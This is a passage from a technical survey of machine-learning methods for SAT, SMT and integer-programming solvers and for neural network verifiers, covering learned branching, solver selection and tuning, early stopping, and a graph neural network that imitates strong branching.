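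The formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (x1 or not x2 or not x3) illustrates the effect of one round if single numbers replace the vectors, plain sums replace the learned functions, and every literal starts at 1. Each clause adds up its three literals and gets 3. Each literal then adds up the clauses it appears in, so x1, which is in both, gets 6. The literals x2, x3 and their negations get 3 each, and "not x1", which appears nowhere, gets 0. After one round x1 has the highest value, and setting it to true satisfies the formula.

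A trained network can detect less obvious patterns, but it cannot distinguish variables that play identical roles. In the pigeonhole formula, each variable represents a pairing of a pigeon with a hole. These pairings are all interchangeable, so the network gives every variable the same score.

### NeuroSAT: predicting the answer

Selsam and colleagues trained their network, NeuroSAT, to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The training formulas were random, had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs. To make a pair, the researchers added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable copy by negating one literal in the last clause. The two formulas differ only in that literal, so simple statistics such as the number of clauses cannot distinguish them. The only training signal was one bit per formula, indicating whether it was satisfiable.

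NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Sorting the literals' vectors into two clusters also yielded a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Anyone can check such an assignment, but NeuroSAT provides no proof for its "unsatisfiable" verdicts. Since half of the formulas are satisfiable, these rates imply that about 22% of those verdicts are wrong.

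Running more rounds of message passing helps NeuroSAT solve problems larger than those in its training data. With about four times as many rounds as in training, it solved 25% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, compared with under 10% when it ran the same number of rounds as in training. This is a striking result for a network trained with only one bit of supervision per formula, but the conventional solver MiniSat easily solves 40-variable formulas. Selsam and colleagues wrote that they saw no obvious path to beating existing solvers.

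They also trained the same design on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This version classified every test formula correctly, probably by memorising the three patterns. In 98% of cases, the contradiction's literals ended up in a cluster of their own. This suggested a more modest use for the network, which could identify the variables that matter so that an ordinary solver could find the proof.

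### The cost of calling a network

A SAT solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second. Selsam and Bjørner (2019) estimated in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* that a single network call on an industrial problem may take hundreds or thousands of milliseconds, even on a graphics processor.

Suppose a solver needs 1,000,000 decisions and makes 10,000 per second, so it finishes in 100 seconds. Suppose also that a network call takes 0.1 seconds. If the network makes every decision and cuts their number by 90%, the calls for the remaining 100,000 decisions take 10,000 seconds. To match the original 100 seconds, the network would have to cut the number of decisions by a factor of about 1,000. A single call before the search takes as long as 1,000 of the solver's own decisions, so it saves time if it eliminates more than 1,000 of the million.

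Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues (2019), in *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*, give a general formula for the running time. In simplified form, let the ordinary solver need T decisions at p seconds each. If the network cuts the number of decisions by a factor S and requires K calls at q seconds each, it saves time only when

(T/S)·p + K·q < T·p.

Designers can improve S with a better network, or they can reduce K. Most later work on SAT has reduced K.

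### NeuroCore: occasional calls

Selsam and Bjørner's NeuroCore runs its network only occasionally. The network predicts which variables appear in an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. To create training data, Selsam and Bjørner ran the solver Z3 for up to 60 seconds on each of a set of problems, taken from SAT competitions up to 2017 and a few hundred hard scheduling problems. If Z3 ran out of time, they split the problem in two and tried again. If Z3 found a contradiction, a proof checker identified the clauses used in the proof. This produced more than 150,000 labelled problems.

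NeuroCore periodically overwrites the VSIDS scores that the solver uses to choose its next branching variable (every 100 seconds in MiniSat). The solver's own updates override the new scores within a fraction of a second, but by then the search may have moved to a more useful part of the problem.

Selsam and Bjørner tested NeuroCore on the 400 problems of the 2018 SAT Competition with a limit of 5,000 seconds. With NeuroCore, MiniSat solved 205 problems instead of 187, Glucose 206 instead of 186, and Z3 170 instead of 161. The MiniSat and Glucose times include the network calls, so these are gains in running time and not just in decisions, but the times exclude sending data to separate machines with graphics processors. On 303 hard scheduling problems with a one-hour limit, Glucose with NeuroCore solved 20% more than Glucose alone.

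Most or all of the gain on the competition problems probably came from periodically resetting the solver's scores rather than from the network's predictions. Of the 18 extra problems that MiniSat solved, 16 were satisfiable, and a satisfiable problem has no core to predict. When Selsam and Bjørner replaced the network's scores in Glucose with random ones, Glucose solved exactly as many competition problems as it had with the trained network. On the scheduling problems, random scores did 2.5% worse than plain Glucose, so the predictions did help there. However, NeuroCore's training data included easier subproblems of those same scheduling problems.

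An earlier version of the paper reported that random scores badly hurt the solver, but that result came from a bug that reset the scores at every decision. Without the corrected control, the competition result would have looked like strong evidence for the network.

### Graph-Q-SAT: learning from trial and error

NeuroCore learns from finished proofs, whereas Kurin and colleagues trained their model, Graph-Q-SAT, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. Graph-Q-SAT receives a penalty of 0.1 for every decision before the problem is solved, so its total reward is highest when it uses as few decisions as possible. For each unassigned variable and each of its two values, the network estimates the total future reward of making that assignment, and the solver makes the assignment with the highest estimate. Graph-Q-SAT represents the problem as a more compact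 graph than NeuroSAT does, with one node per variable and a label on each edge to mark negation.

The researchers trained the model on 800 satisfiable random problems with 50 variables and compared it with MiniSat by counting decisions. The network made at most the first 500 decisions and then handed over to VSIDS. Over five training runs, the median reduction was by a factor of:

- 2.3 to 2.7 on new satisfiable problems of the same size
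- 2.9 to 5.2 on satisfiable problems with 250 variables
- 1.3 to 1.6 on unsatisfiable problems with 250 variables

Much of the network's benefit comes early in the search. VSIDS usually starts with all scores at zero and needs some conflicts before the scores become useful, whereas the network can use the structure of the whole formula from the start. Even ten decisions by the network improved on VSIDS alone.

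With the network limited to ten calls, running time also fell on the 250-variable problems. MiniSat makes about 62,000 decisions on a typical satisfiable problem of that size but only 38 on one with 50 variables, where even a large percentage reduction in decisions saves almost no time.

The model did not transfer well to large graph-colouring problems. On those with 600 variables, it needed about 50% more decisions than MiniSat, although training on smaller colouring problems restored an advantage. Kurin and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it needs more work before it can compete in industrial settings.

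### NeuroBack: one call before the search

NeuroCore's experiments used 20 graphics processors to support 400 parallel runs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) designed *NeuroBack* to run on an ordinary processor, so it calls its network only once, before solving starts. The network predicts phases, the values the solver tries first, and does not influence which variable the solver picks.

The training signal is the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. For example, the formula

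(v1 or not v2) and (v2 or v3) and v2

forces v2 to be true, which in turn forces v1 to be true, while v3 can be either. The backbone is therefore v1 and v2, both true. A wrong first value for a backbone variable always leads to a conflict sooner or later. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 120,286 formulas with known backbones and used it to predict phases for all variables, on the assumption that what it learned about the backbone would carry over to the rest.

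Wang and colleagues tested NeuroBack in Kissat on the 400 main-track problems of the 2022 SAT Competition. With 10 GB of memory, the network could process 308 of them, taking 1.8 seconds on average and 15.6 at most. Of those 308 problems, Kissat solved 203 within 5,000 seconds with NeuroBack and 193 without it, an improvement of 5.2%. They also report that NeuroBack saved an average of 117 seconds per problem.

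This test is better than most because it measures time against a modern solver on competition problems. But the percentage leaves out 92 problems that were too large for the network. NeuroBack runs plain Kissat on those, so the gain over the full set is still ten problems but a smaller percentage. That gain is also modest compared with the effect of NeuroCore's random scores, which let Glucose solve 20 more competition problems without any useful prediction.

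### Single-call designs in 2025 and 2026

Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, also call the network only once, but use it to assign each variable a weight and a preferred value. At every decision, the solver multiplies its own score for each variable by that variable's weight and branches on the variable with the highest product. The single call therefore affects the whole run, while the solver continues to update its scores.

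For each training formula, the program samples 40 sets of weights and values, runs the solver with each, and adjusts the network towards the sets that needed fewer decisions than the others. This requires no cores or backbones. Training each model takes about 8 million solver runs, so the training formulas must be solvable in a fraction of a second. Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate model for each solver and type of problem, then tested it on larger problems of the same type. The table shows how the averages changed, and the times include the network call.

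| Solver and test problems | Change in decisions | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, random, 400 variables, satisfiable | −54% | −69% |
| Glucose, random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | −6% | −41% |
| Glucose, hardest code-breaking problems | −60% | −60% |
| March, random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | −1% | 0% |
| March, hardest code-breaking problems | −66% | −64% |

The second row shows that counting decisions can also understate a gain, since some decisions take much longer to process than others. March, the solver in the last two rows, examines the consequences of each candidate before branching and is very strong on random problems. The network improved March very little, and the time spent calling the network cancelled out the small saving.

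Tönshoff and Grohe also trained the same network design to predict cores and backbones, as NeuroCore and NeuroBack do, and compared the results in Glucose. Their own training method gave shorter running times in every case except satisfiable random problems with 300 variables, where predicting the backbone did better. They could not use core prediction on unsatisfiable random problems, because nearly every variable belonged to the core. This is good evidence that training directly on solver effort works better than imitating a hand-picked property, at least when the test problems resemble the training problems. The evidence is weaker for mixed industrial problems, which the experiment did not include.

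Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, tested their network on mixed industrial problems, with a disappointing result. The network sets the order in which the solver first considers the variables, and the solver then updates that order as usual. They trained it on random problems with 20 to 40 variables and tested it on problems with up to 250. In the solver CaDiCaL, it sometimes cut the number of propagations (values that follow from earlier choices) by more than half on problems with up to 200 variables, but the benefit shrank quickly beyond that. On an ordinary processor, running the network is worthwhile only above about 150 variables, so its useful range on random problems is narrow.

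Eriksson and colleagues found no significant difference in solving time for either CaDiCaL or MiniSat on the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition. They suspect that the solver soon overwrites the suggested order, and that good orders for such problems are hard to predict. To test the first explanation, they reapplied the order at every restart of MiniSat, which made it slower on larger problems. The orders in this test came from earlier runs on the same problems and were what the network was supposed to predict, so a more accurate network would not have prevented the slowdown.

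Another of their findings raises doubts about what the network learned. When trained on one type of label, the network predicted an order that had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct order on random problems, yet it saved about as much work as the networks with more accurate predictions. They conclude that all the networks probably learned some common feature of good variables.

*Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) combines the two approaches. As in NeuroCore, a network predicts which variables are in the core, and the solver periodically adjusts its scores to match. But the network runs only once, before the search, and the solver reuses its predictions for each adjustment. This removes most of NeuroCore's computational overhead, but the predictions don't account for clauses learned during the search.

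The newer experiments therefore support single-call guidance for families of similar problems, but they do not confirm NeuroBack's gain on competition problems. The null result from Eriksson and colleagues does not refute that gain either, because they changed the variable order and not the phases.

### Learning-rate branching: learning without a network

A solver can also learn during a single run, without a neural network or training data. Learning-rate branching, which Jia Hui Liang and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the choice of branching variable as a multi-armed bandit problem. The solver must balance choosing variables that have earned high rewards so far against trying others that might earn more. A variable's reward is how much it contributes to learned clauses.

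While a variable has a value, the solver counts the clauses it learns and how many of them the variable helped to produce. The ratio is the variable's learning rate. When the variable loses its value, the solver updates a running estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest learning rate,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the solver learned 50 clauses and the variable helped to produce 10, the latest rate is 0.2. With an old estimate of 0.1 and α = 0.4, the new estimate is 0.14. The solver then branches on the unassigned variable with the highest estimate.

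Each update takes only a few arithmetic operations, so the solver can use the rule for every decision. But the solver starts its estimates from scratch on each formula, and Graph-Q-SAT helped most at this early stage. Kurin and colleagues suspect that their network may have learned some aspects of the same rule.

### SMT: choosing which statements to use

Some SMT problems contain quantified statements, such as "for every real number x, x > 0". The solver cannot check every x, so it substitutes particular values and looks for a contradiction. Substituting 0 gives 0 > 0, a contradiction, so the statement is false. A problem may contain many such statements, and substituting into the wrong ones fills the solver's memory with useless facts.

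In *Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5*, Jakubův, Janota and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which statements are worth using in the SMT solver cvc5. They labelled a statement from a successful run as useful if the final proof needed a substitution into it. The model is a set of 100 decision trees whose inputs are simple counts, such as the number of equalities in a statement. Decision trees are much faster than a neural network, so cvc5 can call the model many times during a run.

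To limit the effect of the model's mistakes, the solver compares the model's score for a statement with a new random number each time, rather than a fixed cut-off, and uses the statement if the score is higher. Even a statement with a low score is eventually used, so one bad prediction does not permanently remove something the proof needs.

On 2,896 held-out problems from a large library of formal mathematics, the model increased the number solved by cvc5's best single configuration from 1,443 to 1,781, or 23%. The time limit was 60 seconds in both cases and included the model's running time. Without the model, the best combination of six configurations solved 1,614. Choosing statements at random had about the same effect as changing the solver's random seed, which typically adds around 2%. The evidence that the model's predictions are useful is therefore stronger than in NeuroCore's competition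 test.

The gain depends on having many related problems to learn from. Jakubův and colleagues expect more difficulty on general SMT collections, whose problems come from many sources. The method also has little direct use in neural network verification, because the solver looks for one input that violates the property, and there is no "for every" statement to substitute into.

### Integer programming: imitating strong branching

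In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a GNN to imitate the choices of strong branching without its heavy computation. Their graph has a node for each variable and each constraint of the integer program, with an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The nodes and edges also carry information about the current state of the search. One round of message passing sends information from the variables to the constraints and back, and the network then gives each candidate variable a probability.

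For each type of problem, the researchers recorded 100,000 strong-branching decisions on randomly generated examples and trained the network to give the chosen variable a high probability. They preferred imitation to reinforcement learning because an untrained model branches badly, which would make early training runs very long.

They tested the network in SCIP with a one-hour limit, allowing cuts only at the start of the search. The table gives average search-tree sizes and solving times for set covering, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every item and have the lowest total weight. The easy problems are the same size as the training problems, and the hard ones have four times as many constraints.

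| Branching rule | Easy: nodes / seconds | Medium: nodes / seconds | Hard: nodes / seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong branching | 17 / 17.3 | 171 / 411 | none solved in an hour |
| SCIP's default rule | 54 / 9.0 | 1,741 / 60 | 47,299 / 1,677 |
| GNN | 134 / 6.6 | 1,450 / 42 | 29,981 / 1,490 |

On the easy problems, the smaller a method's search tree, the longer it took. With the GNN, the solver built a tree eight times larger than with strong branching but finished in less than half the time. On the hard problems, the GNN used 37% fewer nodes than SCIP's default rule but only 11% less time. For set covering, the network matched strong branching's first choice on only 65.5% of test decisions but still beat the default rule.

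SCIP calls the network at every branching decision, which would be far too slow in a SAT solver. With its default rule, however, SCIP processes only about 30 nodes per second on the medium problems, because each node requires solving linear programs, so a network call adds relatively little time. Branch and bound for neural networks is closer to integer programming than to SAT solving in this respect, since the verifier has to compute new bounds after every split.

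Even here, the network's running time matters. Gasse and colleagues tried larger networks, which made slightly better decisions and produced slightly smaller trees, but total solving time increased. *ML4CO* (2021) reports that the original design could still match the state of the art with careful tuning and suitable training data. It also mentions a faster variant that switches to a small, simple network after the first node of the tree.

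The results were weaker for one of the other three types of problem, finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected. On the medium problems, SCIP's default rule solved all 100 runs in an average of 111 seconds, while the GNN solved 82 and averaged 193 seconds. On the hard ones, the default rule solved 42 and the GNN 29. The GNN had been trained on smaller problems of the same type, so a learned rule can fail to carry over to larger problems even within one type.

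## Experiments on choosing and tuning solvers by machine learning

Machine learning can also speed up solving without changing the search itself. A model can learn from records of earlier runs which solver to use, with which settings and for how long.

### Selection, configuration and the virtual best solver

Algorithm selection uses a problem's features to predict which of several solvers will solve it fastest. The features are numbers that take little time to compute, such as how many variables a formula has or how many neurons in a network are unstable. Algorithm configuration searches for the parameter settings that make one solver work best on a set of training problems. As Haddad, Falque and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperparameter Optimization of Constraint Programming Solvers*, performance can depend heavily on these settings, and finding good ones by hand is slow and usually takes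 expert knowledge.

Suppose two solvers attempt four problems with a limit of 100 seconds each:

| Problem | Solver A | Solver B | Faster of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | timeout | 4 s |
| 2 | 10 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| 3 | 66 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| 4 | timeout | 8 s | 8 s |
| PAR-2 | 70 | 66 | 7 |

The last column shows the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that always picks the fastest solver for each problem. No selector can beat it, so the gap between it and the best single solver, here 66 − 7 = 59, is the most a selector can improve on that solver. A selector whose only mistake is on problem 3 scores 22 and closes 75% of the gap, while one whose only mistake is on problem 4 scores 55 and closes 19%.

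Another option, which needs no prediction, is to run both solvers in alternation on one processor and stop when either finishes. Each problem takes twice the faster solver's time, so the score is 14, better than either imperfect selector. Researchers call a set of solvers used together a portfolio. With ten solvers instead of two, this method would take ten times as long as the virtual best solver, and prediction would become more attractive.

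### SATzilla, FastSMT and MachSMT

SATzilla, which Lin Xu and colleagues described in 2008, made solver selection prominent in SAT solving. It first runs a few solvers briefly to solve easy formulas. If none of them solves the formula, it computes the formula's features, predicts each solver's running time with a trained regression model, and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition.

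The SMT solver Z3 lets users specify the order of the steps it takes to simplify and solve a formula. FastSMT, by Mislav Balunović and colleagues (2018), trains a model to choose each next step, then condenses the model's choices into a short script with "if" conditions, which Z3 can follow without running the model. Balunović and colleagues reported that Z3 solved 17% more formulas this way and was up to 100 times faster.

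MachSMT, by Joseph Scott and colleagues (2021), ranks whole SMT solvers by predicted running time. On data from the 2019 and 2020 SMT competitions, it came first in 54 divisions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a selector must be retrained for each new solver version. A symmetry-breaking solver, not a selector, won the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition. But research on selection continues, and COSEAL (2026), a workshop on algorithm selection and configuration, held a session in May to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. *MFH* (2025) applies selection to 20 tools for verifying ordinary software and reports 91.47% prediction accuracy on more than 15,000 tasks. Accuracy doesn't measure how much time a wrong choice wastes, which can range from a fraction of a second to the whole time limit.

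*DaSAThco* (Chen and Li, 2026) combines solver selection with heuristics written by a language model. The program describes a formula by 21 features and picks one of up to six variants of a small SAT solver, based on which training formulas the new formula most resembles. On 48 formulas from a family absent from the training data, the selector solved 35, compared with 32 for the variant that had done best in training and 29 for a random choice among the variants. The features were therefore useful even on an unfamiliar family, although the test was small and the solver is much simpler than the leading ones.

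### Do neural network verifiers complement one another?

Matthias König, Holger Hoos, Jan van Rijn and colleagues have applied these methods to neural network verification. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier. The allowed pixel change was ε = 0.012 and the time limit was an hour. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

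König measured what each verifier adds to the others in two ways. The marginal contribution is the number of problems the full set would no longer solve without that verifier. The Shapley value is the number of problems the verifier adds when the verifiers join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In the example with solvers A and B, each solves three problems alone and adds one to the other's total. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of 1 and a Shapley value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

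The two measures can disagree sharply. Among the three verifiers that use graphics processors, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems (2,247 of 2,500) on ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits and had the highest Shapley value. Yet its marginal contribution was zero, because at least one of the other two also solved each of those problems.

König's counts also show how many more problems a perfect selector could solve. The table covers the ReLU networks, with 2,500 problems in each row. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

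| Images and hardware | Best single verifier | Solved by at least one | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary processor | VeriNet: 1,799 | 1,913 | 114 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary processor | Neurify: 915 | 972 | 57 |
| Digits, graphics processor | α,β-CROWN: 2,247 | 2,308 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, graphics processor | BaDNB: 2,332 | 2,364 | 32 |

A different verifier leads in each row, and König concludes that the top verifiers strongly complement one another. But within a row, perfect selection would increase the number of solved problems by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Some of this increase would come from avoiding program errors rather than from better search. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 253 digit problems, 251 because of program errors and two because of timeouts, so at least 59 of the 61 extra problems in that row were ones on which it had failed to run properly. Selection is useful to someone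 with an unsupported network, but better software would help just as much.

Simple portfolios of verifiers achieved part of the possible improvement. When VeriNet and another verifier, nnenum, each had half an hour per digit problem, together they solved 1,817 problems, 18 more than VeriNet did with a full hour for each. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

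König's analysis of the 2022 verifier competition gives weaker evidence that verifiers complement one another. α,β-CROWN dominated the other two GPU-based tools, whose marginal contributions were zero in every category. Marabou, which runs on a CPU, still solved 36 problems on convolutional networks that no other tool solved. König attributes the weaker complementarity mainly to the competition's smaller range of robustness benchmarks, which covered 17 networks. The competitors had also tuned their tools to the benchmarks, whereas König ran every verifier with its default settings. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN left 209 regular-track instances unsolved, so a perfect selector could have solved at most 209 more.

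### Tuning the integer-programming solver inside a verifier

Verifiers based on integer programming usually run a commercial solver with its default settings. König tuned 62 parameters of one such solver, Gurobi, inside the verifier MIPVerify and a similar one called Venus. The tuning program, SMAC, fits a model that predicts running time from the settings, uses it to pick promising settings to try, and updates the model with the results.

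No single configuration was much better than the default on average. One could be 500 times faster on one problem and then time out on another that the default solved. König therefore used a method called Hydra to build a portfolio:

1. SMAC searches for the configuration that does best on the training problems.
2. It then searches for another that adds the most to the portfolio. On each problem, a new configuration earns credit only if it beats those already chosen, and loses nothing if it is slower.
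3. After four rounds, König discards any configuration that did not help on a separate set of validation problems.

The remaining configurations run in parallel until one finishes. Tuning took 192 hours, plus time for validation. For each digit classifier, König used 92 training problems, 92 validation problems and 9,816 test problems.

The table compares the portfolios against the default settings when both get the same total processor time. PAR-10 is like PAR-2 but counts a timeout as ten times the limit. The PAR-10 scores are in processor seconds and cover only problems that at least one of the compared methods solved.

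| Verifier and network | Default: timeouts / PAR-10 | Portfolio: timeouts / PAR-10 | Improvement in PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robustly trained digit classifier | 17.66% / 20,117 | 14.96% / 8,478 | 2.4 times |
| MIPVerify, ordinary digit classifier | 1.57% / 2,969 | 1.38% / 1,844 | 1.6 times |
| Venus, robustly trained digit classifier | 9.76% / 6,534 | 6.10% / 636 | 10.3 times |
| Venus, ordinary digit classifier | 1.63% / 1,975 | 0.58% / 272 | 7.3 times |
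| Venus, collision-avoidance networks | 1.75% / 1,314 | 1.17% / 443 | 3.0 times |

For the first row, König's headline 4.7-fold improvement is relative to default Gurobi on 32 cores, which used processor time less efficiently than default Gurobi on one core. The 10.3-fold improvement depends heavily on how timeouts are scored. Each Venus timeout counts as 144,000 seconds, and the 379 problems on which only the default timed out make up roughly nine-tenths of the default's score. König also switched off Venus's own cuts so that SMAC could tune Gurobi's, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the portfolios reduced timeouts in all five comparisons.

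Whether tuning saves time overall depends on how many similar problems the tuned solver then has to solve. The 192 hours of tuning come to about 70 seconds per image when spread over 9,816 images. The collision-avoidance networks had only 152 test problems, so the average saving of 871 seconds per problem adds up to about 37 hours, far less than the tuning took.

Tuning also needs training problems that the solver can sometimes finish. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the collision-avoidance problems, so SMAC had too little information to tell good settings from bad ones. König therefore left that combination out. König acknowledges that tuning alone cannot make a verifier work on networks far beyond those it can already handle.

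Later work has gone beyond tuning Gurobi's settings. Kaulen and Hoos (2026) applied automated configuration to α,β-CROWN itself. Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, studied choosing an algorithm for each verification problem separately, which requires features that describe the problems.

### Learning when to give up

Timeouts can take up nearly all of a verifier's running time. In one set of 500 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 193 and timed out after ten minutes on each of the other 307. The timeouts took 51.2 of the 51.7 hours of total running time.

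In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to recognise early which verification runs will time out. Some features describe the problem at the start, such as the first bounds, the number of unstable neurons and how close an attack came to finding a violation. Others track the search, such as the current bounds, the depth of the search tree and the share of cases already closed. Every ten seconds, a set of 200 decision trees predicts whether the run will time out. If the model's confidence in a timeout is above 0.99, the verifier stops and reports "unknown".

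Kaulen and colleagues tested three verifiers on up to 11 benchmarks each and found that early stopping reduced running time by 64% on average. For α,β-CROWN, the total over all 11 benchmarks fell from about 326 to 71 hours, but the verifier missed 17 of the 5,785 problems it had solved without early stopping. On the 500 problems above, its time fell from 51.7 to 2.5 hours and it solved one fewer problem. The savings were smaller where timeouts were rare. Early stopping saved no time for Oval, another of the verifiers, on a small convolutional network, because Oval had solved 958 of the 980 problems without it.

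These figures come from simulations on logs of completed runs and exclude the time needed for training. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate models for each verifier and benchmark, using four-fifths of the problems to predict results for the rest. For the set of 500, the training runs alone would take about 41 hours, so early stopping saves time only if many more problems of the same kind follow. Early stopping does not solve more problems by itself, though the time it frees could go to another verifier.

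### Soundness and unfamiliar problems

None of these methods changes how a solver reasons. A selector starts an existing program, a tuner uses settings the program already offers, and early stopping ends a run without a verdict. So, as with learned branching, a bad prediction cannot make a solver report a false property as proved, provided that the solvers are sound under all the settings used.

A portfolio that accepts the first answer is only as reliable as its least reliable solver, and a tuner or selector that rewards speed could favour an unsound verifier. Training data should therefore include problems with known answers.

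Speed is much harder to guarantee, because a solver's ranking can change greatly from one set of problems to another. In König's comparison, nnenum solved 1,754 of the 2,500 problems on ReLU digit classifiers, close to the best CPU result, but only 76 of the 2,500 on CIFAR-10 photographs. A selector trained only on digits could easily pick nnenum for photographs. The ranking also depends on ε, the size of the allowed pixel change. On digits, most of the other CPU verifiers beat Marabou by a wide margin when ε was small, but Marabou matched or beat them when ε was large.

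Tuned settings can also do worse than the originals on new problems. Chen and Li tested a SAT solver whose heuristics a language model had optimised on a mixed training set. On one unfamiliar family of 50 formulas, it solved one more formula than the original solver, but its PAR-2 was worse, at 614 compared with 595.

Early stopping can fail even on familiar benchmarks if there are few examples to learn from. On one benchmark where the verifier VeriNet solved few problems after the first ten seconds, the models of Kaulen and colleagues wrongly stopped 53% of the runs that would have succeeded after that point. Anyone using the results to estimate the network's robustness would then count some robust images as undecided. Kaulen and colleagues did not test models trained on one benchmark on another, so their results do not show how often this would happen on an unfamiliar network.

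Including the default settings in a portfolio can limit the slowdown from poorly chosen configurations. If four configurations share the processor time equally and one is the default, no problem takes more than four times as long as with the default alone. Under a fixed time limit, though, the portfolio can still fail to solve problems that the default would solve. On the robustly trained digit classifier, König's portfolio for MIPVerify solved 378 problems on which default Gurobi, running on one core, timed out, but it timed out on 108 that the default solved.

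## Experiments on imitating strong branching with a graph neural network

Lu and Kumar used learning to change the search itself, rather than to select or tune a verifier. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019, published at ICLR 2020), they trained a GNN to imitate strong branching and used it to choose which neurons to split when verifying the robustness of image classifiers. This was the first learned branching rule for neural network verification, though not the first use of learning in the field. An extended version, *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2021), mentions earlier work in which one network learned to compute bounds for another.

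The GNN roughly halved both the running time and the number of branches compared with BaBSR, the best hand-designed rule of the time. The experiments used small classifiers and a slow method of computing bounds, and both affect how far the result applies to later verifiers.

### The classifier as a graph

Gasse and colleagues trained a GNN to imitate strong branching inside SCIP. They had to build a graph from the variables and constraints of each integer program, whereas in verification the classifier is already a graph. Lu and Kumar's GNN has a node for every input, every hidden neuron and the output, and an edge wherever the classifier has a weight.

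Each node has a few numbers that describe the current case of the search. For an input node, these are the two ends of its allowed range and its value in the latest linear-programming solution. For a hidden neuron, they are its bounds l and u, its bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum) and its part of the primal and dual solutions. The verifier already has these solutions because it has just solved a linear program to bound the case.

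The primal solution gives a value for every neuron at the point where the relaxed output is lowest. These values show where the relaxation differs from a real ReLU. Suppose a neuron has l = −5 and u = 5, and the solution sets its input z to −1 and its output y to 2. The triangle relaxation allows this, but a real ReLU would output 0, so splitting the neuron would rule the solution out. The dual solution gives each constraint a number that measures how strongly the bound depends on it. A neuron can have a large gap between its relaxed and true outputs and still be a poor choice for splitting if the bound hardly depends on its constraints.

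The GNN turns these numbers into a vector for each node in two sweeps:

1. The forward sweep goes from the inputs to the output. For each neuron, the GNN adds up the vectors of the previous layer, multiplied by the classifier's own weights, and combines the sum with the neuron's features.
2. The backward sweep goes from the output towards the inputs. Each neuron's vector now takes in information from the layer after it.

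If each node held a single number instead of a vector, a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 from nodes with values 3 and 4 would receive 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 in the forward step. Small trained networks then combine this result with the neuron's bounds, bias and solution values.

In NeuroSAT, each round of message passing moves information one edge further, so carrying information between the first and last layers of a deep classifier would take many rounds. Two sweeps are enough to give every neuron information from all the layers before and after it. This suits the task because earlier layers determine how uncertain a neuron's value is, and later layers determine how much that uncertainty affects the output.

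A final small network converts each unstable neuron's vector into a score, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. Stable neurons get no score, which meets the condition for completeness. All hidden neurons share the same update functions, so the GNN can run on a classifier of any width or depth.

### Measuring what a split achieves

To imitate strong branching, the GNN needs a measure of how good each split is. Let L be the lower bound for the current case, which is negative. Splitting neuron v gives two halves with lower bounds L1 and L2, and the measure is

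m_v = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The bound has to rise by −L to settle the case, and m_v is the average fraction of that rise that the two halves achieve. It is 0 if neither half improves the bound and 1 if the split settles both halves.

Suppose L = −10. A split that gives bounds of −4 and −2 has m_v = (−4 − 2 + 20)/20 = 0.7. Another split gives +30 and −10, a much larger total improvement, but its m_v is only (0 − 10 + 20)/20 = 0.5. The min terms ignore any improvement above zero because a half with a bound of +30 is no more settled than one with a bound of 0.

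For the two-neuron network from the first section, m_v ranks the neurons in the same order as the product score. For the property f ≤ 0, the starting bound in standard form is −2/3. Splitting neuron 2 brings both halves to 0, so its m_v is 1. Splitting neuron 1 gives 0 and −1/2, so its m_v is (−1/2 + 4/3)/(4/3) = 5/8, whereas its product score was a quarter of neuron 2's. Because m_v takes an average, it penalizes lopsided splits less than the product score does. With L = −10, a split that settles one half and leaves the other at −10 has an m_v of 0.5, the same as a split that brings both halves to −5, but its product score would be zero.

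### Training examples and the loss

Generating training examples with strong branching is slow. In the tests below, BaBSR took a little under a second per branch, including the time to compute bounds for both halves. At that rate, trying 1,000 unstable neurons would take about 15 minutes and yield one training example.

To save time, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching only on the candidates that BaBSR's quick scores rated highly and on a random sample from each layer. They included the random sample because a GNN trained only on promising splits could not learn to recognise bad ones. They also used a fast heuristic to reach a randomly chosen stage of the search, then labelled the subproblem there with strong branching, rather than running strong branching throughout. This gave them examples from early and late in the search for many different properties.

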